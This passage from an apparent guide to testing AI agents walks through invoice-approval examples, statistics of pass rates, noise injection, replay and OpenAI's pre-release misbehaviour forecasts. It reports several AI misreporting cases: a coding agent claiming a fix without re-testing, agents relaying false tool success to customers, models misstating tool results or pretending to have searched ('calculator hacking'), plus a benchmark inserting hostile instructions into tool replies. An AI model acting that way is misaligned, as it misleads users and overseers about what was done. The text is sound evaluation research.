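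Having a language model read the log and name the faulty step is cheaper but less reliable. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still describes such judges as expensive and potentially unreliable on long runs. Known answers help here too. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), all three methods of reading logs located faults more accurately when the judging model had the correct answer. A team with short invoice runs and a known answer for every stage is much better placed to locate faults this way than these researchers were.

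### The correction loop

After finding the fault, the team repeats four steps until the agent passes:

1. Make one change.
2. Rerun the exact case that failed.
3. Rerun all the other cases.
4. Run cases that the developers have never seen.

*When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026), a case study from September 2026, describes an AI agent that skipped the second step. The coding agent, based on Claude, was building a data-processing system to a detailed specification. The system took 242 seconds to process a document that it had split into 18 parts, because it made its network calls one after another. The agent changed the code to make several calls at once, tested the change on a smaller document and reported that the fix worked, but it never timed the 18-part document again.

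The fix may have worked. But if the time was spread evenly, each part took about 13 seconds, so a three-part document would have needed only about 40 seconds even before the change. A document that small also puts little strain on the service that receives the calls. With 18 parts, the service might slow down or start rejecting calls, which the smaller test could not have revealed.

The same session shows why a team that finds a fault should look for it elsewhere in the code. One component returned links to items that it had left out of its results, which crashed the display. The coding agent later made the same mistake in a second place. If a programmer has connected the wrong total to the invoice comparison, somebody should check the credit note code for the same error. Madduru observed a single session with one agent, so the study cannot show how common such mistakes are.

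Confirming a fix for an intermittent failure takes more than one rerun. If the agent fails a case in one run out of five, a single rerun will pass 80% of the time even if the change did nothing. Fourteen passes in a row would be convincing, since an unrepaired agent would do that only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴).

The third step catches repairs that break something else. For example, a programmer might make the comparison use the first line of the order instead of the order total. The $512.00 case has only one line, so it would pass, but correct invoices with ten lines would fail.

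When many results change at once, the team can compare the two versions case by case. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test for this, which considers only the cases whose result changed. Suppose a new version fixes 12 cases and breaks three. Fifteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The team still has to explain the three broken cases, because one of them might be a payment to the wrong supplier.

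Overall scores don't reliably show small improvements. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each configuration. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. At the median level of variation between runs, confirming a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version of the agent, and confirming a one-point improvement takes about 36.

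An invoice agent would probably need fewer runs than the programming agents, which solved at most about 64% of the tasks, so chance could change their scores considerably. If an invoice agent has a 98% chance of success on each of 500 cases, its score has a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points, and the same calculation gives seven runs to detect a one-point improvement.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

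The company set the 1% limit, so the developers should not tune it. For other decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold. For example, to judge whether "fasteners, assorted" covers a box of zinc-plated bolts, the agent might give each invoice a mismatch score from 0 to 100 and hold those that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more invoices for the wrong goods but also holds more correct ones.

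Suppose a false hold costs $15 in staff time and a missed mismatch costs $300 on average. The team tests the agent on 500 correct invoices and 500 with the wrong goods, but in live work only 20 invoices in 1,000 are mismatched.

| Hold at or above | Correct invoices held | Mismatches missed | Cost on the 1,000 test cases | Expected cost per 1,000 live invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 0% | $1,125 | $2,205 |
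| 40 | 5% | 5% | $7,875 | $1,035 |
| 60 | 2% | 15% | $22,650 | $1,194 |
| 80 | 1% | 40% | $60,075 | $2,547 |

A threshold of 20 is cheapest on the test cases, but only because half of them are mismatches. At the live mismatch rate, 40 is cheapest, with 60 close behind. If a missed mismatch cost $200 instead of $300, 60 would be slightly cheaper than 40. It would be sensible to get a better estimate of that cost before adjusting the threshold further.

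If the score were an accurate probability of a mismatch, *p*, the team could calculate the threshold directly. Approving costs 300*p* on average, and holding costs 15(1 − *p*). Holding is cheaper when *p* exceeds 15 / (15 + 300), or about 4.8%.

A threshold helps only if mismatched invoices tend to score higher than correct ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and asked each for its confidence after every task. Stated confidence matched the average success rate more closely in recent models than in older ones. But it had generally become better at separating successes from failures on only one benchmark, and on the other it was worse in some of the newest models. A team should therefore measure how well the scores separate mismatched from correct invoices in its own data.

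A threshold can also stop working when the data change. In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) chose a threshold for a program that detects security flaws, then applied the same threshold to code from a later period. A flawed piece of code still scored higher than a sound one about 78% of the time, but no flawed piece reached the threshold, so the program detected none of the flaws.

### Tuning repeatedly on the same cases

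Every time developers change the agent and keep the version with the best score, they also select for luck. If 20 versions of the instructions each make the agent right 90% of the time, and their errors on a 100-case test are unrelated, the best version will score about 95 on average. The developers will think they have halved the error rate, but the agent will still get only about 90% of new cases right. Real versions tend to fail the same cases, so the effect is usually smaller. But developers who read the failures may also write instructions that fit the particular invoices in the test.

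This is why the fourth step of the loop uses held-back cases. Someone outside the development team should keep them and, ideally, report only whether the agent passed. Once the developers have studied a held-back failure and changed the agent because of it, that case should join the ordinary ones and a new case should take its place. Thresholds should also be tested on cases that weren't used to choose them. The $1,035 in the table is probably a little optimistic, because the team chose the threshold that looked best on the same cases.

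Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that a program can generate anew rather than fixed sets of cases. This is easy for invoices, but new names and amounts show only whether the developers have fitted the agent to the old ones. It is better to also reserve entire kinds of invoice for testing, such as those with partial deliveries.

### What a test without failures proves

An agent that passes every case may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

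*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every case.

| Cases, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.95%, or about 30 wrong decisions for a company that receives 1,000 invoices a month. This upper bound has to be calculated separately for each kind of error. If only 20 of the 100 cases were mismatches, the agent could be missing up to 13.9% of mismatches.

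With one failure in 100 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7%. A team that wanted to allow one failure and still keep the bound at 2.95% would need about 160 cases, and should set both numbers before the test. If the team repairs the agent after a failure, the result is a new version, and strictly speaking the old version's passes don't count toward it.

### Running the same case repeatedly

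An agent with a 95% chance of success on a case has a 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The probability of *k* successes in *k* runs is usually called pass^k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that raising the single-run rate to the power *k* gives pass^k only if the runs are independent, and often they are not.

Eight clean runs do little to rule out an agent that fails 5% of the time, because such an agent has a 66% chance of passing all eight. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

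Estimates of pass^k from a few runs are also very unstable. Ten runs, for instance, are too few to estimate how often an agent succeeds eight times in a row. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The standard estimate is the share of possible groups of eight runs that contain only successes. Only one of the 45 groups qualifies, so the estimate is 2.2%, whereas raising the 80% success rate to the eighth power gives about 17%. With nine successes the standard estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%.

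Repeated runs can help to identify the kind of fault. An average success rate of 95% on 100 cases could mean that the agent always passes 95 of them and always fails the other five. Pass^8 is then 95%, and the five cases probably share a wrong instruction or an implementation error. The same average could also mean that each case has a 5% chance of failure on every run. Pass^8 is then about 66%, and the model is more likely to be inconsistent.

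Published results fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview, one of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them in all five attempts. The actual figure was 15.5%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and almost always failed others. Rabanser and colleagues, who ran each task five times, found only modest consistency even in the newest models.

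### When 100 cases are worth fewer

The formula for the upper bound assumes that the cases are independent. A designer who writes ten invoice templates and fills each with ten sets of names and amounts has 100 cases, but the ten variants of a template share a layout and a kind of error. If the agent can read one, it can probably read them all. If variants always pass or fail together, the designer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound after a perfect score is 25.9% instead of 2.95%.

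If each template has *m* variants and the correlation between their results is *r*, *n* cases give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, 100 cases give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test scores, cites Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that allowing for repeated samples of the same item can more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the number of cases by nine, so 100 cases would be worth about 11. In part of their study, Le and Huynh avoided counting repeated samples as separate cases. They had 200 explanations of security flaws, from 50 pieces of code under four conditions each, and based their statistics on the 50 pieces. Likewise,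 a team that runs 20 invoices five times each has 20 cases, not 100.

Even when the cases are independent, the bound applies only to the population the team sampled. If a generator chooses invoices at random from everything it can produce, a perfect score on 2,995 of them supports a failure rate below 0.1% on that generator's invoices. The result provides no evidence about credit notes if the generator never produces them. Cases that designers picked because they seemed difficult help find faults, but the formula does not apply to them because they are not a random sample.

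### Writing the pass condition

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, keeping the different measures separate, and considering extra runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. Rabanser and colleagues similarly report safety violations separately from their overall score. For the invoice agent, the company might require:

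- no missed mismatch in 300 independent mismatched invoices, which puts the upper bound just under 1%;
- no more than five false holds in 300 independent correct invoices, for an upper bound of about 3.5%;
- eight correct decisions out of eight on each of 20 invoices close to the limit;
- no forbidden action, such as changing a supplier's bank details, in any run.

The company should also work out how often a good agent would fail these conditions. An agent that misses 0.1% of mismatches has a 74% chance of passing the first condition, but at 0.5% the chance drops to 22%. The third requires 160 correct decisions, so an agent that is right 99% of the time on such invoices would pass it only once in five attempts. A team that just reruns the test after each failure will eventually pass by luck, so the conditions should also state how many attempts the team may make and require new cases for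 each.

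## Adding noise to the inputs in measured steps

An agent that passes its clean cases can handle tidy documents and tools that always work. The next phase adds noise, meaning any departure from those conditions, such as a crooked scan or a lookup tool that times out. The designers keep the agent unchanged and vary one property of the input at a time, so they know what caused any change in its decisions.

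### One change at a time

Suppose a company skips this phase and runs the agent on live invoices, and the share of correct decisions falls from 99% to 90%. The live invoices have worse scans, unfamiliar layouts and more partial deliveries, and the lookup tool is slower during office hours. One or more of these could have caused the drop. If the designers instead blur only the scans in 200 clean cases, any clear drop in accuracy must come from the blur.

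Designers should start with cases the agent can already solve. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted faults in agents' tools and ran each faulty case only if the same agent had first solved the clean version. But one clean success can be luck. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every case and the designers keep 100 cases it has passed once, it will fail about five of them on the next run even without noise. The designers need to rerun the clean copies alongside the noisy ones, or they will blame the noise for those failures.

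Each version of the agent should also face the same noise. *ENVS* (2026), which covers agents that operate a desktop computer, gives each test task one interruption from a fixed schedule, so every model gets the same one. *ReliabilityBench* draws a random number at each tool call to decide whether the call fails, so in one comparison the two agents faced different numbers of faults, 47 and 52. An invoice team can avoid this difference by generating the faults once and storing them with the cases.

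The same approach works for comparing ways to recover from faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) keeps the faults the same and changes the recovery policy.

### Kinds of noise, and when the answer changes

The table applies six kinds of noise to the $512.00 invoice on a $500.00 order, which the agent should hold when everything is tidy.

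| Kind of noise | The answer is still "hold" | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and scanning | A stain hides the unit price but not the total | The stain hides the total as well: escalate |
| Missing or contradictory fields | The supplier's telephone number is missing | The lines add up to $512.00, but the printed total is $500.00: escalate |
| Irrelevant material | Four pages of delivery terms precede the invoice | Never, if the material really is irrelevant |
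| Tool errors and delays | The order lookup times out once, then works | The lookup is down all day: escalate |
| Events during the task | Another supplier's invoice arrives | The buyer amends the order to $12.80 a unit: approve |
| Changed requests | A clerk asks for an email report, then for a spreadsheet instead | A clerk says the supplier has withdrawn the invoice: make no decision |

The 1% rule compares totals, so a stain on the unit price alone doesn't matter. Once the stain also covers the total, nobody can tell from the document whether the invoice is within the limit. But the hidden state still contains $512.00, and a program that calculates the expected answer from it will produce "hold". The test would fail an agent that sensibly escalated and pass one that guessed "hold". The designers should change the expected answer to "escalate" if a colleague can't read the total on the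 stained page.

Noise can change the steps an agent should take even when the correct outcome stays the same. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, defines a correct response to each of its four kinds of noise: waiting out a delay, repeating an action that did not register, closing a pop-up, and going back a page after a repeated action. In *Gaia2*, which uses a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) could add noise to existing scenarios without writing new answers because their grader checks only actions that change something.

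Events during a task also test an agent's speed. In Gaia2, the simulated clock keeps running while the model thinks. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 0% on the time-sensitive tasks in its high-reasoning setting, but 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped counting its thinking time. An invoice agent could also react too slowly if a buyer cancels an order a minute before the daily payment run.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, show how to keep the answers in step with the noise. Their benchmark has 398 clean scenarios and 182 altered ones, in areas such as email, finance and customer service. To make an altered scenario, a language model changes a tool's response in one of five ways:

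- it buries the useful data in a long reply;
- it replaces the reply with an error;
- it returns several plausible matches instead of one;
- it leaves out part of the data;
- it inserts hostile instructions.

The model then rewrites the expected actions and grading criteria. If a tool now fails, the new expected actions leave out every later step that depended on it. If a search returns several matches, the agent should ask which one the user means before going on. Long replies and hostile instructions don't change the expected actions or criteria, because the agent should carry on as before.

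In one altered scenario, a customer wants a list of recent orders. The tool returns only three of the five orders, with two values missing and a note that the total is five. The agent should make the same tool calls as in the clean version, but its reply should list the three orders, point out the missing values and say that the tool returned three orders but gave a total of five.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 on a platform from Vectara, where most of the researchers work, averaged 74.8% overall. That score combines clean and altered scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much the alterations lowered performance. Comparing the averages of the two groups wouldn't measure this reliably either, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as task length. Length alone had a large effect, with the same model's score falling from 82.3% on scenarios with one round of tool calls to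 51.2% on those with seven. Comparing each altered scenario with its own clean original would give a fair estimate.

### Response curves

The designers draw a response curve by running the same cases at several noise levels and recording the results at each. Scan resolution is a convenient example because it has a natural unit. In the invented results below, a person could still read every total. The figures are for 1,000 live invoices, 20 of them mismatched, and use the earlier costs of $15 for an unnecessary check by staff and $300 for a missed mismatch.

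| Dots per inch | Correct decisions | Needless escalations | Mismatches approved | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 990 | 10 | 0 | $150 |
| 200 | 979 | 20 | 1 | $600 |
| 150 | 938 | 60 | 2 | $1,500 |
| 100 | 792 | 200 | 8 | $5,400 |

The success rate isn't enough by itself because it doesn't measure the cost of errors. At 100 dots per inch, this agent is right 79.2% of the time, and its errors cost $5,400. An agent that never escalated and approved 18 of the 20 mismatches would be right 98.2% of the time, but its errors would cost the same amount.

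Retries raise running costs because they require extra tool calls. In *ReliabilityBench*, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and needed 1.2 extra tool calls per fault. A more complex agent, which reviews its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52 and needed 1.8 extra calls per fault.

Published curves of score against noise level are rare and often rough. Froger and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 160 scenarios at four noise levels. It scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% at the low level, 23.8% at the medium level and 8.1% at the high level. The rise at the low level is only six scenarios and could easily be chance, and even the fall to 23.8% isn't conclusive by itself. The fall to 8.1% is too large to be chance. But the researchers varied both the rate of tool errors and the frequency of irrelevant events, so the curve doesn't show which of them lowered the score.

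Nathani and colleagues tested how phone assistants handled tool failures and irrelevant notifications separately. When 40% of tool calls failed, Claude still completed at least 40% of its tasks, while Llama's success rate fell from 20% to 8%. When they instead sent up to six irrelevant notifications a minute, Claude's results barely changed, but those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got noticeably worse. A team that measures the two effects separately can see which weakness to work on.

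*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 24 models. The researchers identified common kinds of noise in logs of real conversations and added them to existing benchmarks. User noise includes vague or contradictory requests and changes of subject. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete replies and false data. The table shows the share of tasks that each of three models solved on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

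| Model, with reasoning switched on | No added noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Qwen3-Max had the best clean score but lost 31 points to tool noise, while o3 lost only 13. A company that chose its model on clean results alone could therefore pick one that handles noise poorly.

Tool noise lowered every model's τ²-bench score more than user noise did. This doesn't prove that faulty tools are the bigger problem in practice, because there is no common unit for comparing a vague request with a failed call. The noise was also unusually harsh, since Wang and colleagues revised their noise generator's instructions to reduce a strong reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The results therefore reflect performance in bad conditions more than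 in average ones.

### Tools that report a success that did not happen

Silent faults are more dangerous than timeouts, because a timeout produces an error message that the agent can detect. Suppose the agent sets the $512.00 invoice to "held" and the tool returns "success", but the status never changes. The agent tells the buyer that the invoice is on hold, and the payment system pays it.

He and colleagues tested five model configurations, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, with this kind of fault in an airline's booking system. The tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. They used a case only after showing that an agent could use its ordinary tools to discover that the reservation was unchanged before relying on the false report.

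In 101 of the 141 runs in the main analysis, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. Most of these agents had not seen contradicting evidence beforehand. In 57 runs, no contradicting record ever appeared in what the agent read, and in another 27 it appeared only after the agent had relied on the report. In the remaining 17, the agent saw the unchanged reservation first and relied on the report anyway. Instructing agents to read the record again after every change might prevent the first 84 failures, but it would do little for the other 17.

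The models also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged record in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the record and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs.

In a separate comparison, the researchers removed only the interface's cue to read the reservation back. The agent then read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. For an invoice agent, a line in the tool's reply prompting it to confirm the new status might be a simple and effective safeguard.

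### Testing combinations

Two kinds of noise may do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Designers can test for this with a small factorial design, in which they run the same cases with neither kind of noise, with each alone and with both, then compare the shares of correct decisions.

| | Order lookup always works | One lookup in five fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good scans | 98% | 95% |
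| Poor scans | 94% | 80% |

Poor scans alone lower accuracy by four percentage points, and failing lookups alone lower it by three. If the effects added up, the agent would be right 91% of the time with both. The actual figure is 11 points lower, a gap statisticians call an interaction. A plausible cause is that the agent can't read the order number on a poor scan and has to search by supplier and date instead. If that takes four lookups, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, up from 20% for a single lookup.

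Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate combines the errors of all four cells. With 200 independent runs in each cell, the standard error of the gap is about 3.8 points, so a gap of 11 points is convincing. With 50 runs in each cell, the standard error is about 7.5 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

Testing every combination of noise soon requires too many conditions. Six kinds of noise at three levels each make 3⁶ = 729 combinations. A team can instead pick one realistic level for each kind and test 22 conditions: the clean condition, each of the six kinds alone, and the 15 possible pairs. This smaller design will miss problems that occur only when three or more kinds are present at once.

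*ReliabilityBench* combined three levels of variation in the wording of requests with two levels of tool faults. The reported success rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, fell from 96.9% with no rewording or faults to 84.0% at the worst combination. The paper also tested some faults singly and reported that rate limiting, where a tool refuses requests because too many were sent, did the most harm. However, the agent succeeded in 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) with rate limiting and 77 of 80 (96.25%) with a mixture of faults, a difference too small to support ranking the faults.

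### Where to stop

As with the clean cases, the company should set its limits before the first run. For example, it might let the agent approve at most 5% of mismatched invoices and needlessly escalate at most 5% of the rest. In the table of scan resolutions, the agent meets both limits at 200 dots per inch and neither at 150. The designers would stop there, and could test at 175 to find more exactly where the agent starts to exceed the limits.

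Here too, it is safer to apply the limit to the 95% upper bound than to the measured rate. With one miss in 20 mismatched cases, the measured rate is 5% but the upper bound is 21.6%, so each noise level needs many mismatched cases.

The noise at which the agent fails matters only if it occurs in practice. The team can check recorded invoices to see how many real scans fall below 200 dots per inch. If hardly any do, it can move on to the next kind of noise. Otherwise it can repair the agent and start again from the clean cases, or send poor scans straight to staff. Ignoring the weakness would be risky even if it cost little on average, because a dishonest supplier could learn to send poor scans on purpose.

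At some resolution, people can no longer read the totals either. The expected answer then becomes "escalate", so the success rate should recover unless the agent is guessing.

### Why real faults are harder

Artificial noise is usually tidier than real noise. *MobileBench-OL*, for instance, uses prepared template pages for its waiting screens and pop-ups because testers can't reliably obtain real ones at random. An agent tuned on these templates may learn to recognise them. *ENVS* partly guards against this by reserving 24 of its 153 noise generators for evaluation.

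Treating failures as independent is a bigger problem. Suppose the order lookup fails on 1% of calls and the agent tries up to three times within a minute. If the failures are independent, all three attempts fail for one invoice in a million (0.01³). But a real lookup tool may be down for an hour at a time, for a total of about seven hours a month. The average failure rate is still 1%, but retrying within a minute hardly helps, and about ten invoices in every 1,000 get no answer. If the outages come at the end of the month, when most invoices arrive, the number will be higher. *ReliabilityBench* injects faults independently from call to call. Its heaviest setting includes cascading failures, but the published experiments did not use it.

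Faults in documents can also occur together. A supplier that installs new billing software may change its layout, drop the order number and switch to decimal commas on the same day. If a test added each of these faults independently to a random 5% of invoices, only about one invoice in 8,000 (0.05³) would have all three. In live work, every invoice from that supplier would have all three.

An agent's work can fail even when every tool responds normally. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* gives the examples of a changed input format, a delayed approval and a later system that rejects the agent's output. AWS considers this the category of disruption that teams most often miss.

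Designers can make artificial noise more realistic by assigning faults to all of a supplier's invoices or all the calls in an hour, instead of to single invoices and calls. They still have to guess which faults occur together, and a wrong guess could leave the worst combination untested.

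## Replaying real records and measuring the gap between test and live behaviour

People who add artificial noise to test cases have to guess which faults occur together, but past invoices contain the real combinations. The next phase is therefore replay, in which the agent works through recorded invoices with tools that cannot reach the live systems. The team can compare the agent's decisions with those staff made at the time, although staff make mistakes too.

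### Running the agent on last quarter's invoices

A replay for the invoice agent has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of last quarter's invoices.
2. Restore the company's records to the moment each invoice arrived.
3. Connect the agent's tools to the restored copy.
4. Run the agent and save its decision.
5. Compare the decision with the one staff made, and investigate every disagreement.

Restoring the records to their state at the time of the original decision is easy to get wrong. An agent that checks a March invoice against today's payment records will see that the company has already paid it and hold it as a duplicate. If the buyer raised the price on the order in April, after a dispute, an agent that reads the amended order will approve an invoice that staff rightly held.

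Suppose the agent and the staff agree on 970 of 1,000 invoices, and a senior clerk finds that the staff were wrong on 12 of the other 30. The agent then made 18 known errors. It may have made more among the 970, because an overcharge that both missed counts as agreement. The clerk should recheck a random sample of the 970. If the sample contains 100 invoices and all are correct, the agent and the staff could still share an error on up to 2.95% of the 970, or about 29 invoices.

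Even a replay without a language model may not reproduce the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code, unchanged, from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps. Under the settings they reconstructed from the archive, only 42 runs reproduced the printed output, database changes and benchmark verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 did.

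Most of the 29 mismatches were harmless. In 25 of them, the output first differed in a message about when a login expires, and at least 24 of these runs still made the same database changes. The other four runs printed the right output and got the right verdict but left different data behind, so a team that compared only outputs and verdicts would have missed them.

Even when their databases match, two reconstructions of the same run can behave differently. Liu and Lu found one run whose two reconstructions passed every check, then added a logout to both. In one, an earlier login still worked and the agent's account could change a playlist. In the other, the repeated logins had all produced the same token, so logging out also cancelled the earlier login. An invoice system can hold similar hidden state in a cache or a half-finished session.

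### When the agent departs from the record

In March, a clerk approved the $512.00 invoice by mistake. In the replay, the agent holds the invoice and writes to the supplier, but the team has no reply to give the agent because nobody wrote to the supplier in March. The central difficulty of replay is that the record covers only what followed the original decision, so once the agent acts differently, the team has to stop the run or invent what happens next.

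Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a recording becomes useless, using a small and a larger language model on programming tasks. One model worked through a task to the end. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the state of the run at 30% and at 70% of its length and let the other model continue from each point. As a control, the original model did the same. The table gives the share of the remaining recorded actions that came before the new run first differed from the recording.

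| Switch | Point in the run | After the switch | Control, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model to larger | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small model to larger | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Larger model to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Larger model to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, at least 92% of the remaining recording described situations that never arose. The comparison matches exact commands, so it counts different commands as a departure even if they do the same job. A recording can also be a poor guide to the behaviour of the model that made it. The small model departed from its own recording in over 90% of the control runs, even at temperature 0.

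Gonuguntla also tested a shortcut, predicting the result of a switch from the second model's own recording of the same task. The predictions were right 97–100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The shortcut predicted failure for all three switched runs that succeeded, and success for two that failed. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and better models might be easier to predict.

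Web agents can diverge just as fast. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action an agent had chosen at its first step and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs.

Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one decision-maker would perform from the records of another. A standard correction gives each recorded run a weight:

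weight = product over all steps of (new agent's probability of the recorded action / old agent's probability of it)

Weighting the recorded runs makes those that the new agent would be likely to produce count for more. But if the new agent takes the recorded action half the time at each of ten steps, it will follow a given recording to the end only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰), and the estimate will rest on very little data. Weighting also fails for actions that nobody tried. If clerks never questioned overcharges below 2%, no weighting of their records can show how suppliers respond to such questions.

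The invoice agent is fairly easy to test by replay because most of its steps read records without changing them. It can open the documents in any order, and the restored records will still be right. Replay alone can therefore test its first decision on whether to approve, hold or escalate. Only the correspondence after a hold needs simulated people.

### OpenAI's forecasts from past conversations

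OpenAI has used replay to predict how often new models will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid most of the counterfactual problem by replaying only one response per conversation. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, keeping everything up to that message and deleting what followed.
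2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, count how often it occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to live conversations and compare.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. It excludes business customers and any chat with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about work that arrives as PDFs.

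The baseline for predicting the direction of change was a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the live rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for these prompts. Across all tracked categories, including those the prompts did not cover, replay was correct 84% of the time.

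The 92% and 54% are 12 and 7 out of the same 13 cases. The two methods differed on only five of these, and replay was right on all five. If the methods were equally accurate, all five would favour the same method about one time in 16, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Three of the five concern extremist content, where none of the models had failed on the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change.

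Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of behaviour and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always a hundred times more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

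Williams and colleagues also tested replay formally against this naive forecast. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* instances of a behaviour in *N* live responses, their measure of error is

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Replay had a lower loss than the naive forecast for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so it showed no overall advantage. Measured by the ratio of forecast to live rate, replay was more accurate than the naive forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

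The table shows two forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were better than the previous model's rate and two that were worse, all per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model, live | Forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

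The first forecast is very accurate, but the one for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. The loss formula gives most weight to common behaviours, so the overall result depends on a few rows. Replay would have beaten the naive forecast if the row for invented facts were excluded, but would have been much further behind if the row for misstated tool results were excluded instead.

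The history of the analysis also calls for some caution. The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the live results, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved system. Once they had seen the results, they found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, both of which had favoured replay. Correcting the mistakes raised the p-value for the comparison with the difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers no longer count that result as confirmation. To their credit, they published all three versions.

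Replay can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search would have found it before release. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. A replay of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Splitting the forecast error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations after release. The inputs are then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the live rate must come from the environment or from chance. The two errors multiply:

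forecast / live rate = (forecast / own-record rate) × (own-record rate / live rate)

The own-record rate is how often the behaviour occurs when the new model is replayed on its own conversations. The first fraction measures the effect of the change in inputs, and the second measures the effect of the environment. Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 responses in live use, 20 times when the new model is replayed on its own conversations, and 24 times when it is replayed on the old model's, which is the forecast. The inputs contribute a factor of 1.2 and the environment a factor of 0.5. These partly cancel, so the forecast is 60% of the live rate.

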